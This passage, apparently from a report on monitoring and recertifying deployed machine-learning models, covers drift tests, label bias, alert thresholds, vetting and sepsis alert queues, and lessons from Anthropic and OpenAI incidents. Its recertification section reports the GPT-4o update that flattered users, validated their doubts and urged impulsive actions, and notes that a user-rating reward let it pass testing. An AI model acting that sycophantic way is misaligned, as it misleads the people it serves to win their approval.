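| Data | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas | WATCH, change-point version | Podkopaev and Ramdas, change-point version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast when both methods were limited to a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm. Most of that advantage disappeared in the versions designed to find a change point, which limit only how often false alarms occur, though WATCH needed much less computation.

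The WATCH guarantee depends on accurate reweighting, which the Podkopaev and Ramdas test doesn't need. The guarantee also requires that a new case not depend on the order of the cases before it, though it may depend on which cases they were. Early versions of the paper left out this condition, but Prinster and colleagues say the correction doesn't affect their experiments.

### When labels are late or incomplete

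If hospital staff learn after 30 days whether a patient survived, a monitor that tracks deaths will always be at least 30 days behind. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that such a delay makes the estimated performance out of date but otherwise sound, as long as neither the delay nor the choice of cases to label depends on the model's decision or the correct answer.

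That condition fails if staff check only the cases that the model flags. Suppose a satellite records 100 launches among 100,000 hot spots, and the classifier flags 88 of the launches and 20 harmless events. Analysts who check only the 108 flagged hot spots will correctly find that 81 percent of the warnings were right. But they will know only about the launches the classifier caught, so they will measure a detection rate of 100 percent. They would get the same figure if the classifier had caught only 50 launches.

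Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) describes it in software that searches patient records for a disease.

The usual remedy is to also check a random sample of unflagged cases and weight each one to represent the many that nobody checked. In the satellite example, though, only 12 of the 99,892 unflagged recordings are missed launches, so a random sample of 1,000 would have only about an 11 percent chance of including at least one. Analysts could sample more heavily from recordings that scored just below the 0.8 threshold. This would help them find launches that the classifier narrowly missed, but not one that it scored at 0.01.

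Missing labels can also make a model look worse than it is. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) considers a model that alerts clinicians when it gives a very high or very low probability. The clinicians' response makes labels for these easy cases more likely to go missing, so the labelled cases that remain are harder than average. In simulations, reweighting the labelled cases recovered the true performance. This works if the chance of a missing label depends only on information in the record, not on the correct answer itself.

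An operator who can afford a few labels can stretch them with a second model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the second model to guess the correct answers for a large number of unlabelled cases, and a small labelled sample to correct for its mistakes:

estimated error = apparent error on unlabelled cases + (true error − apparent error) on labelled cases

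"Apparent error" is how often the deployed model disagrees with the second model's guesses. If the apparent error is 5 percent on the unlabelled cases and 6 percent on the labelled ones, and the true error on the labelled ones is 8 percent, then the estimated true error on the unlabelled cases is 5 + (8 − 6) = 7 percent.

The limit on false alarms holds no matter how bad the second model is, provided the labelled cases are representative of current data. A poor second model only delays the alarm. In one experiment, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200. Its average error rate passed the allowed maximum at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and a method that used only the true labels raised one at about step 530.

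That is a fairly small gain, and both methods were slow. Each step supplied one labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones, so even the combined method needed about 220 labels after the error rate passed the limit before raising an alarm. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a 25 percent chance of a false alarm in most of their experiments. Allowing a smaller chance would have lengthened the delays.

### Tests on inputs and outputs

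Without labels, an operator can still use a two-sample test to check whether recent data differ from the data used at approval. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares one measurement at a time, such as background brightness. For each level of brightness, it compares the share of recordings below that level in the two samples, and its result is the largest difference it finds. If 90 percent of the approval recordings but only 70 percent of this week's are below some level, the result is at least 0.20. With 200 recordings in each sample, a result above about 0.14 is significant at the 5 percent level.

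Testing each pixel of an image separately doesn't work well because there are far too many. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of reducing images to a few numbers before testing them. Using the outputs of a trained classifier worked best. The test then compares the classifier's current mix of answers with its earlier mix. This can miss a change in the images, however, because many different images produce the same output.

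The results of drift tests depend heavily on sample size. With 20,000 recordings in each sample, a difference of 0.014 is significant, so a satellite that makes millions of recordings will show "significant" drift almost all the time. Small samples can hide real drift or, with some methods, cause constant false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed. The population stability index, which compares histograms and is common in industry, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but on fewer than two days with 200 records a day.

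Another method in Singh's comparison, maximum mean discrepancy, rarely gave a false alarm but detected almost none of the real changes. Singh concludes that a standard correction for repeated testing greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed tables don't support this, since the counts are identical with and without the correction.

Even a perfect two-sample test would show only that the new data differ from the old. Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking whether the difference is harmful by training a second classifier to tell new data from old, then having someone label the cases it is most confident are new. This requires only a small number of labels, on the cases most likely to reveal a problem.

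### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A more ambitious approach estimates the error rate itself without labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that uses the confidence a classifier assigns to each answer. Suppose the classifier gets 30 of 1,000 held-out cases wrong. Engineers find the confidence level that exactly 30 of those cases fall below, say 0.7. If 90 of the next 1,000 unlabelled cases fall below 0.7, the engineers estimate an error rate of 9 percent. Across image and text datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

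Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method can work for every kind of shift. Inputs and outputs alone reveal the error rate only if some further assumption determines how likely each answer is for each input. Take an invented classifier that labels every bright recording a missile and every dim one harmless. In the test data, half the events are missiles, and 90 percent of missiles and 20 percent of other events are bright. The classifier is wrong 15 percent of the time, and 55 percent of recordings are bright. Later, only 34 percent are bright. There are at least two possible explanations:

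- Missiles have become rarer but look the same as before. They must now make up 20 percent of events, and the error rate has risen to 18 percent.
- The mix of recordings has changed, but a bright recording is as likely as before to show a missile. The error rate has fallen to 13.5 percent.

The recordings and the classifier's outputs are identical in both cases, so no calculation from them alone can determine whether performance has improved or declined. An operator who knows which explanation is right can calculate the error rate, but that knowledge has to come from another source, such as intelligence about another country's missile tests.

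These estimates are still useful despite the proof, because many real shifts lower a model's confidence on the cases it gets wrong. They fail when the model is confidently wrong. For example, if a commercial rocket's plume looks just like a missile's, the classifier can mislabel the rocket without any drop in confidence.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, combined this kind of estimate with constant checking. They trained a second model to predict where the first would make large errors and tracked how often it predicted one. Even when the second model predicted the size of errors poorly, it caught between 40 and 90 percent of the large ones. The limit on false alarms holds if cases that the second model wrongly marks as errors don't become more common in use. They found only small violations of this assumption in their experiments,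 but an operator without labels can't check it. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so the test can still miss a real decline.

### When drift and performance come apart

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Ontario. The first wave of COVID-19 provided a natural test, because a new disease appeared and many other patients stayed away. A two-sample test on the images and model outputs detected the change, with some delay, but the model's average AUC across 14 findings, a measure of how well it ranked patients, hardly changed.

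An operator could read this as a false alarm, since the model still did its job. Kore and colleagues read it as a reason to monitor inputs as well as performance. Their view has some merit. COVID-19 wasn't one of the 14 findings, so the AUC could not show whether the model was useful for patients who had it. Software extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports, and the pandemic may have affected its accuracy. The average also hid some changes, since scores for individual findings changed more than the averages did when the researchers artificially altered the mix of patients.

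In the same study, the drift test's sensitivity varied widely. It detected a 5 percent increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30 percent. With samples of 500 images, the test never detected a growing share of male patients, while with 4,000 it did so once the increase reached 40 percent.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues reported a more controlled comparison in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (October 2026). They altered the numbers inside two chest X-ray models in ways that the final layer ignores, so the models' answers stayed the same. A monitor on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on the outputs never did. The first monitor correctly detected a change, but that change could not have affected any patient.

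The researchers then tested both models on images altered in 30 ways, such as blur, noise and rotation. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97 percent of cases and the output monitor in 52 percent. A simple measure of the shift in average output probabilities best predicted how much the Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome) would worsen. It predicted the loss of AUC poorly, and the internal monitor did better. An operator therefore has to decide which kind of decline matters before choosing a monitor.

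Both main models fell short of the quality standard that Badea and colleagues had set in advance, which weakens the study as evidence about good clinical models. But two further models that met a lower standard gave the same result in the six trials with unchanged answers. Some of the image changes even improved calibration, so an alarm can accompany an improvement. The calibration monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) may also raise an alarm when a model becomes better calibrated, even though it uses outcomes as labels.

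### Monitoring language models

Language models are harder to monitor because more can change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the users' prompts, the model itself, the documents it retrieves, its tools and its refusal rules. Open-ended answers also often have no single correct label. The paper suggests turning the system's behaviour into a sequence of scores and testing the sequence for a change, but someone still has to choose scores that reflect quality.

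An operator can more easily detect that a supplier has changed the model than that its performance has dropped. Without access to the model's files, an operator can send the same short prompt every hour and record the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) did this for 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two providers declined to give details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to detect changes at low cost with only an ordinary user's access. Neither test establishes that a model has got worse.

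A service can also get worse when its model hasn't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three infrastructure bugs reduced the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. At first, the company had trouble distinguishing users' complaints from the normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to a passage quoted in Simon Willison's post *Anthropic*. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

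Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published by Anthropic, traces the complaints to three separate changes in its products. The model's weights were unaffected, so comparing hashes would not have detected the problem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that each change affected different users at different times, which made the symptoms confusing. In both cases, user complaints prompted the investigation. Officers' reports would matter just as much for a language model in a warning centre, and its operator should test the whole system as well as the model.

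### Which alarms resemble a record check?

An arrest record is evidence of something a person may have done. A foreign travel record is usually just evidence that their circumstances have changed. Alarms about models differ in the same way:

| Monitor | Labels needed in use | What an alarm indicates | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart or CUSUM on errors | Yes | More errors than expected | Arrest record |
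| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Yes | Average error above the tolerance | Arrest record |
| Zhang and colleagues | A representative sample | Average error above the tolerance | Arrest record |
| WATCH | Yes | Answers no longer fit the inputs as before, or inputs have changed too much | Arrest record, usually |
| Accuracy estimated from confidence | No | More errors, if the assumption about the shift is right | An unconfirmed tip |
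| Two-sample test | No | Different inputs or outputs | Travel record |
| Version test for a language model | No | The supplier has probably changed the model | Travel record |

A drift alarm, like a travel record, can still be worth following up. Engineers can use it to decide when to collect new labels, and it may come long before any errors are found. But an official who withdrew a model because of a drift alarm alone would sometimes withdraw one that worked well.

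The monitors available for the missile classifier depend on the type of error. Analysts should usually learn within an hour whether a warning was false, because a real missile would appear on radar or land, so they could run CUSUM on false warnings every day. They learn of a missed launch only if another source reports it, and launches are rare. In personnel vetting terms, the operator can keep something like a criminal record of false warnings, but its evidence of missed launches will mostly be indirect, like travel records and tips.

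## How should alert thresholds be set, and what do false alarms cost?

A stricter alert threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed or late detections. The best setting therefore depends on how rare the problem is and on the consequences of each kind of error, including the time reviewers spend on alerts.

### Why most alerts about rare problems are false

Suppose that 1 cleared person in 10,000 is a serious risk, such as a spy. An automated check flags 80 percent of these people and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. With these invented figures, a population of one million would divide as follows:

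| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious risk | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 80 of the 10,079 alerts are true, or about 1 in 126. In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of real cases that the check flags and f the share of other people it flags, then

share of alerts that are true = bs ÷ (bs + (1 − b)f)

Catching more of the serious risks would hardly make the alerts more reliable. Even if the check caught all 100, 99 of every 100 alerts would still be false. For half of the alerts to be true, the check would have to wrongly flag only about 1 person in 12,500, instead of 1 in 100.

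When the same check looks for a more common problem, a much larger share of its alerts are correct. If 1 person in 100 had a serious unreported debt, about 45 percent of the alerts would be correct. An agency's success at finding debts is therefore poor evidence that it can find spies.

### Many monitors, checked every day

False alarms also add up when an operator checks one model again and again. Suppose engineers run 20 tests a day on the missile classifier, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. In a year they should expect

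20 × 0.01 × 365 = 73

false alarms. If the tests are independent, these will fall on about 66 different days. In practice several monitors often react to the same event, since a large wildfire can raise both the background brightness and the number of high scores. The yearly average is still 73, but the alarms bunch together on fewer days.

The usual measure of this trade-off is the average run length, the average number of checks until an alarm. It should be long while nothing is wrong and short once a problem has begun. If each check independently has probability p of raising an alarm, the average run length is 1/p, so a daily test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate runs for 100 days on average before a false alarm. Individual runs vary widely, and the chance of a false alarm in the first ten days is about 10 percent.

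A stricter threshold lengthens both kinds of run. In the table, the monitored figure follows a bell curve, each day is independent of the last, and a fault raises the figure's average by one or two standard deviations.

| Threshold (standard deviations above normal) | False alarms a year from 20 monitors | Average run with no fault, one monitor | Average days to detect a two-deviation fault | Average days to detect a one-deviation fault |
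|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 73 | 100 days | 3 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 years | 6 | 44 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 86 years | 44 | 741 |

At the strictest setting, false alarms almost disappear, but one monitor takes six weeks to detect the larger fault and two years to detect the smaller one. CUSUM would detect small changes sooner with the same number of false alarms.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

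Let p be the probability that a case is a real problem, F the cost of investigating a false alarm and M the cost of ignoring a real problem. Investigating makes sense when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a wasted investigation costs $4,000 and a missed problem costs $400,000, staff should investigate any case with more than about a 1 percent chance of being real. The spy alerts, at 0.8 percent, would fall just short. If a missed spy cost $1 million, the cut-off would drop to 0.4 percent, and the alerts would be worth investigating even though more than 99 in 100 are false. If the software ranks cases by suspicion, staff should apply the cut-off to the least suspicious case it flags, because the average alert may be worth investigating even when the weakest ones are not.

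The hard part is estimating M. In personnel vetting, it depends partly on how long a problem would otherwise have continued. DCSA estimates that continuous vetting identifies problematic behaviour three years earlier for high-risk positions and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report, FY2025 Quarter 4/FY2026 Quarter 1*. Those numbers look high, because if problems begin at random times and reinvestigations happen on schedule every five or ten years, the average gain can't exceed two and a half or five years, respectively. Late reinvestigations might explain the difference.

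Under this rule, the missile classifier and the monitors on it need very different thresholds. Officers receive a launch warning when the classifier's score reaches 0.8, and a false warning could contribute to a catastrophic decision. A false alarm from a monitor might take an engineer an afternoon to investigate. The operator can therefore set the monitors to alert much more readily, provided that an alert leads to a review and not to an automatic shutdown.

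The rule also treats F as fixed, but when reviewers are busy, each false alarm delays the cases behind it, so the harm it does increases with the number of alerts.

### What vetting alerts contain

Even an accurate alert can waste a reviewer's time. The record may be trivial, like a small debt, or it may describe something serious that the person reported months ago. Other alerts are errors because the record belongs to someone else. Better identity matching would reduce these errors and a higher threshold would remove trivial alerts, but neither would filter out issues people have already reported. The software needs access to those earlier reports to do that.

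FBI fingerprint notices cover several kinds of events. ClearanceJobs Blog's *Continuous Vetting Rap Back Program Update* (2024) reports 2,232 alerts that year among about 602,000 enrolled people. Arrests accounted for 1,258 of the alerts. Others concerned warrants or court decisions on existing charges, and one arose because a dead person's fingerprints turned up at a crime scene.

GAO told Congress in February 2026 that the number of alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025. Later totals appear only as bars in a chart in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics, FY2026-Q3*. The chart's scale runs to 180,000, which suggests that at least one recent quarter was well above 100,000.

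The Council calls an alert "actionable" if it contains something not previously known, whether or not anyone acts on it. Other alerts repeat what the person or someone else had already reported. The Council reports an average of 1.13 actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. ClearanceJobs' *How Security Clearance Reform Makes All of Government More Efficient* (2024) gives enrollment as 4.4 million, which would mean about 50,000 actionable alerts a quarter. So perhaps half of all alerts repeat something already reported, though the figures come from different periods.

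Alerts can increase without an increase in misconduct. The Performance Accountability Council's *Personnel Vetting Quarterly Progress Update, FY24 Q2* (2024) attributes one jump in alerts to a large batch of investigative files, adjustments to data sources and more reporting by cleared people and security managers. Agencies also seem to count alerts differently. Jamison reports that the Department of Homeland Security alone handled more than 500,000 in a recent quarter, several times the total GAO gave.

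According to minutes from NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that advises on industrial security, 98 percent of all applications and reinvestigations ended in favourable decisions. That figure isn't specific to alerts, but it suggests that disqualifying problems are rare.

The same minutes contain a rare measure of errors late in the process. Before the government can deny or revoke a contractor's clearance, it must state its reasons in a document that lawyers review. Over the past year, lawyers reviewed 1,024 of these documents and rejected 90, nearly one in eleven, as factually or legally inaccurate, even though investigators and adjudicators had already worked on the cases.

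### The queue behind the alerts

The queue of pending alert investigations tripled to 27,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, growing by about 200 cases a day. In *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System*, Justin Overbaugh (2026), then DCSA's acting director, told Congress that the agency carried out 7,600 investigations focused on specific issues in all of fiscal 2025. At that pace, 27,000 would take three and a half years. DCSA has presumably sped up since then, but it would have to work much faster to clear the queue soon.

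The follow-up work also affects people who never caused an alert. DCSA had aimed to reduce its total inventory to about 80,000 cases by the end of the fiscal year, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics, FY2026-Q2*. Instead, the inventory rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to over 152,000 because of the alerts and a surge in requests for other investigations. (The Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report, FY2026 Quarter 3* gives 121,000 for the same quarter, perhaps because it leaves out alert follow-ups.) The Council warns that the larger inventory could slow background investigations, so new employees may wait longer for a first clearance because of alerts about other people's old debts.

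Contractor employees whose moves to new posts are on hold have to wait whether the alert is true or false. ClearanceJobs reports that when contractors raised the delays at a NISPPAC meeting in September 2026, DCSA officials replied that some people are hard to reach, for example because they have changed employers. The contractors suggested involving the company's security officer sooner, since that officer usually knows where the person is. This improvement would take little effort and would not require changing any threshold.

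The cost of an alert also depends on how the agency responds. The Department of Energy now reinvestigates people when continuous vetting finds something questionable instead of on a fixed schedule, so a false alert there can cost as much as a full reinvestigation.

### A sepsis alarm in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, a maker of hospital record software, sells a widely used model that regularly scores each patient's risk of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) measured the model's false alarms and misses across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

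Patients developed sepsis in 7 percent of the hospital stays. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays and missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but flagged more patients.

The model also often flagged sepsis that doctors already knew about. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time. That is about 1 in 38 of the 6,971 stays with an alert, a much smaller share than the share of alerts that were correct. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues found that the Epic model ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.87, when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for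 sepsis, and to about the level of guessing when they counted only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have been picking up the doctors' own suspicions.

The number of sepsis alerts then rose during the COVID-19 pandemic, though no one had changed the threshold. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts rose by 43 percent while the number of patients fell by 35 percent, and the share of patients with an alert went from 9 to 21 percent. The study did not check how many alerts were correct, and severe COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, so some of the increase may have been justified. But the extra alerts came when staff had little time to respond to them. The University of Michigan's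 hospital turned its alerts off in April 2020, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021).

Alert fatigue is the tendency of people to respond less to alerts as they receive more of them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) measured it among primary care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*. Clinicians became 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. They also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats.

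One study suggests that clinicians will keep responding to alerts if enough of them turn out to be right. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) studied a different sepsis model in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system and its effects on sepsis treatment timing*. The model flagged 82 percent of sepsis cases, and clinicians evaluated 89 percent of its alerts and confirmed 38 percent of those. The result isn't directly comparable with the Michigan one, and some of the researchers have a financial interest in the company that sells the model.

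A looser alert threshold can cause the organisation to miss more problems overall, even though the software misses fewer, because reviewers may overlook more real problems when they get more alerts. For example, they might catch 95 percent of the real problems flagged to them when they get 10 alerts a day, but only 60 percent when they get 100.

### Ways to reduce the burden

An operator can set two thresholds, a low one to start an automatic step and a higher one to call a person. For the classifier, software could log any monitor that passes 2.33 standard deviations and call an engineer only if the same monitor passes it again the next day. With 20 monitors, this would give less than one false alarm a year, instead of 73. It would detect the two-deviation fault from the earlier table in about 10 days on average, compared with about 23 days for a single stricter threshold with the same number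 of false alarms. The calculation assumes that one day's figure doesn't depend on the last, which wouldn't be true during a week-long wildfire.

Grouping alerts helps when several have the same cause. A failing sensor might set off a dozen monitors, but an engineer needs only one message with the details attached. In vetting, an arrest, a warrant and a later court decision could go into a single case. Clinicians respond less to repeated alerts, so grouping should reduce fatigue as well as work. However, a second fault that begins during the first may be filed under the same incident, so the software should reopen the case when the pattern of alerts changes.

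Sorting alerts by risk puts the serious ones first, but it may save less work than you might expect from the large share of low-risk alerts. The Department of Homeland Security rated 92 percent of its alerts low-risk, 6 percent medium and 2 percent high, and its average review took 13 days. As a hypothetical example, suppose a low-risk alert takes five minutes to review, a medium-risk one an hour and a high-risk one eight hours. Low-risk alerts would then take only about a quarter of the total review time, while high-risk alerts would take more than half.

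Closing all the low-risk alerts unread would therefore save a quarter of the work, but the department doesn't know how many serious cases it would miss. If one in a thousand of those alerts had the wrong rating, it would miss 460 serious cases every three months. The department could estimate the number by fully reviewing a random sample of low-risk alerts, which would also show whether the ratings were getting worse.

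DCSA's eVetting service already uses fixed rules to approve cases with no issues or only low-risk ones, which leaves adjudicators more time for difficult cases, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report, FY2026 Quarter 2*. The service made more than 102,000 favourable decisions in 2025. But a fixed rule for approving a clean file is easier to check than a model used to decide which alerts matter.

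The agency now wants to use AI more widely. In its strategic plan (DCSA, 2026), it promises to route work by risk and bring at least ten AI pilots into full use by early 2027, though "people will own every trust decision". In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), one official described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" before passing the result to a human. The headline claim is about speed, not how often the software sets aside something important.

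AI triage could help with the base-rate problem. In the spy example, suppose a second model dismisses 90 percent of the false alerts and 5 percent of the true ones. Reviewers would have about 1,076 alerts instead of 10,079, and 7 percent of them would be true instead of 0.8 percent, but four more spies would go undetected. The second model can do this only if it has information that the first check didn't use. It would also be a deployed model, so its operator would need to monitor it and check a sample of the alerts it dismisses.

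Whatever alerts remain need enough people to review them. In the simplest model of a queue, where alerts arrive at random, the average time to clear one is

1 ÷ (daily capacity − daily arrivals)

A team that can clear 100 alerts a day clears each one in about a tenth of a day on average when 90 arrive daily, but takes a full day when 99 arrive. Above 100, the backlog grows without limit. An organisation should therefore keep spare capacity for surges, such as those caused by the pandemic or a new data source. Prioritising urgent cases alone can't fix a shortage of capacity.

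Adding capacity at one stage can also move the backlog to the next. When DCSA worked through its backlog of investigations, the surge of completed cases created a backlog of about 12,000 at adjudication, according to the NISPPAC minutes. Old software is another problem. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed said delays to DCSA's new computer system had disrupted continuous vetting.

The operator of a single missile classifier would find alerts much easier to staff than DCSA does. Even 73 false alarms a year, at half a day each, would take less than two months of one engineer's time. That time is well spent if it means finding a fault in such an important system within days. An organisation with 100 such models would get 20 false alarms a day at the same settings, and would need the two-step thresholds and grouping before it had enough staff time to look at every alert.

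## Which events should trigger recertification?

An operator should recertify when the model, the system around it, its data or its use changes, or when someone learns that the tests missed something. How much new evidence the operator needs depends on which results the event could have affected. The table lists triggers from existing rules and others based on recent failures.

| Trigger event | Evidence the operator can usually keep | Evidence to renew |
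|---|---|---|
| New weights or retraining | Tests of the sensor, hardware and other software | All accuracy results, compared case by case with the old version |
| Changed prompt, tool or software around the model | Tests of parts the change can't reach | Tests of the whole system, old against new |
| Changed serving hardware or numerical precision | Accuracy results, if outputs still match | A comparison of outputs on each type of hardware |
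| New sensor or data source | Tests of hardware and software behind the sensor | All accuracy results, on data from the new source |
| New use, place or user group | Results for each category of case | The alert threshold, local tests and tests with the new users |
| Monitoring alert | Everything, until a review confirms a problem | Whatever the cause puts in doubt |
| Incident | Results that the cause could not affect | Tests on cases like the one that failed |
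| Newly discovered class of fault | Results for the faults already tested | A new test, run on every version in use |

### New weights

Retraining can change the model's answer to any input, and an unchanged average score doesn't prove that the new version is safe. Suppose the old classifier misses 30 of 1,000 test launches and the new one also misses 30, but only 10 launches are on both lists. The detection rate is still 97 percent, yet the new version misses 20 launches that the old one caught. If all 20 came from the same launch site, the classifier would have a new blind spot.

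Engineers can reuse their labelled recordings for this comparison, but not indefinitely. Suppose they test 20 retrained versions, all exactly as good as the old one, and keep the top scorer. With 1,000 launches, each measured detection rate has a standard error of about half a percentage point. If the versions' errors are independent, the top scorer will look about one point better than it is.

An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, then in use in ChatGPT, triggered testing, but the tests missed a serious problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff knew something was wrong. That night they reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing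 instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI had tested the new weights before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched anyway because of the users' response. It had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI would probably have caught the problem by asking the old and new versions the same question several times, with the user stating a different opinion each time, and counting how often each version changed its answer to match.

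The trial with users was a poor substitute because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the only evidence is testers' judgement.

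### Prompts, tools and surrounding software

A one-line change to a prompt can make a system worse. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no loss of quality. After users complained, engineers removed lines of the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days and promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the prompt.

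Another of that spring's changes was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept losing the record of why it had done things. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, partly because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle that long. To catch it, a tester would have had to resume such a session and continue for several turns. Tests after a software change should therefore include the unusual conditions that the change was written for.

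The missile classifier is easier to check because engineers can rerun old recordings. If every score is identical under the new software, the earlier accuracy results still apply. This check works less well for a language model whose output is partly random.

### Hardware and numerical precision

Moving a model to a different chip can change its outputs even though its weights stay the same, because chips store numbers with limited precision and may round them differently. If the warning threshold is 0.8, rounding could lower a missile's score from 0.8001 to 0.7999 and suppress the warning. Engineers should compare the scores on both chips, including many cases near the threshold. If the differences are few and tiny, most of the earlier evidence of the model's accuracy would still apply. Large differences would suggest a fault.

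One of the three faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025 came from a mismatch in numerical precision. To write each word, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next word and picks at random among the likely ones. On one type of chip, parts of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. These parts could produce different results for which word was most likely, and the most likely word was sometimes left out of the selection. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024, then removed it in August 2025 when they released new code that they believed had solved the problem.

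The workaround had been hiding another bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most likely words sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). The new word-selection code was the trigger here. Comparing the fast method with an exact one on the same inputs, at many batch sizes, would probably have exposed the bug before release.

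The second fault came from a server configuration that Anthropic deployed on 25 August. It occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. An automated search for unexpected characters should catch this, and the company has added one to its release process.

The third fault, which was harder to spot, began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8 percent of requests, but a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers raised the share to 16 percent in the worst hour of 31 August. Both the new servers and the traffic change were trigger events, although few operators would think to list the second.

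The fault would have been hard to detect early with a test of average quality. Suppose the wrong server cuts the share of correct answers from 90 to 70 percent. With 0.8 percent of requests affected, the overall share falls by only 0.16 points, and a test would need about 316,000 random questions for that drop to equal three standard errors. With 16 percent affected, it would need about 800. But sending 100 questions of ordinary length to each group of servers would reveal the 20-point difference at once. A log comparing each request's length with the type of server that answered it could reveal the error without any test questions.

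### New sensors and new uses

Every recording the missile classifier scores comes from the satellite's sensor, so replacing the satellite puts all of the classifier's accuracy results in doubt. If the old satellite still works, both can record the same region for some months while engineers compare the classifier's scores for the same events. Wildfires and gas flares would provide plenty of evidence about false alarms, but the satellites might record few launches, which would leave little evidence about missed ones.

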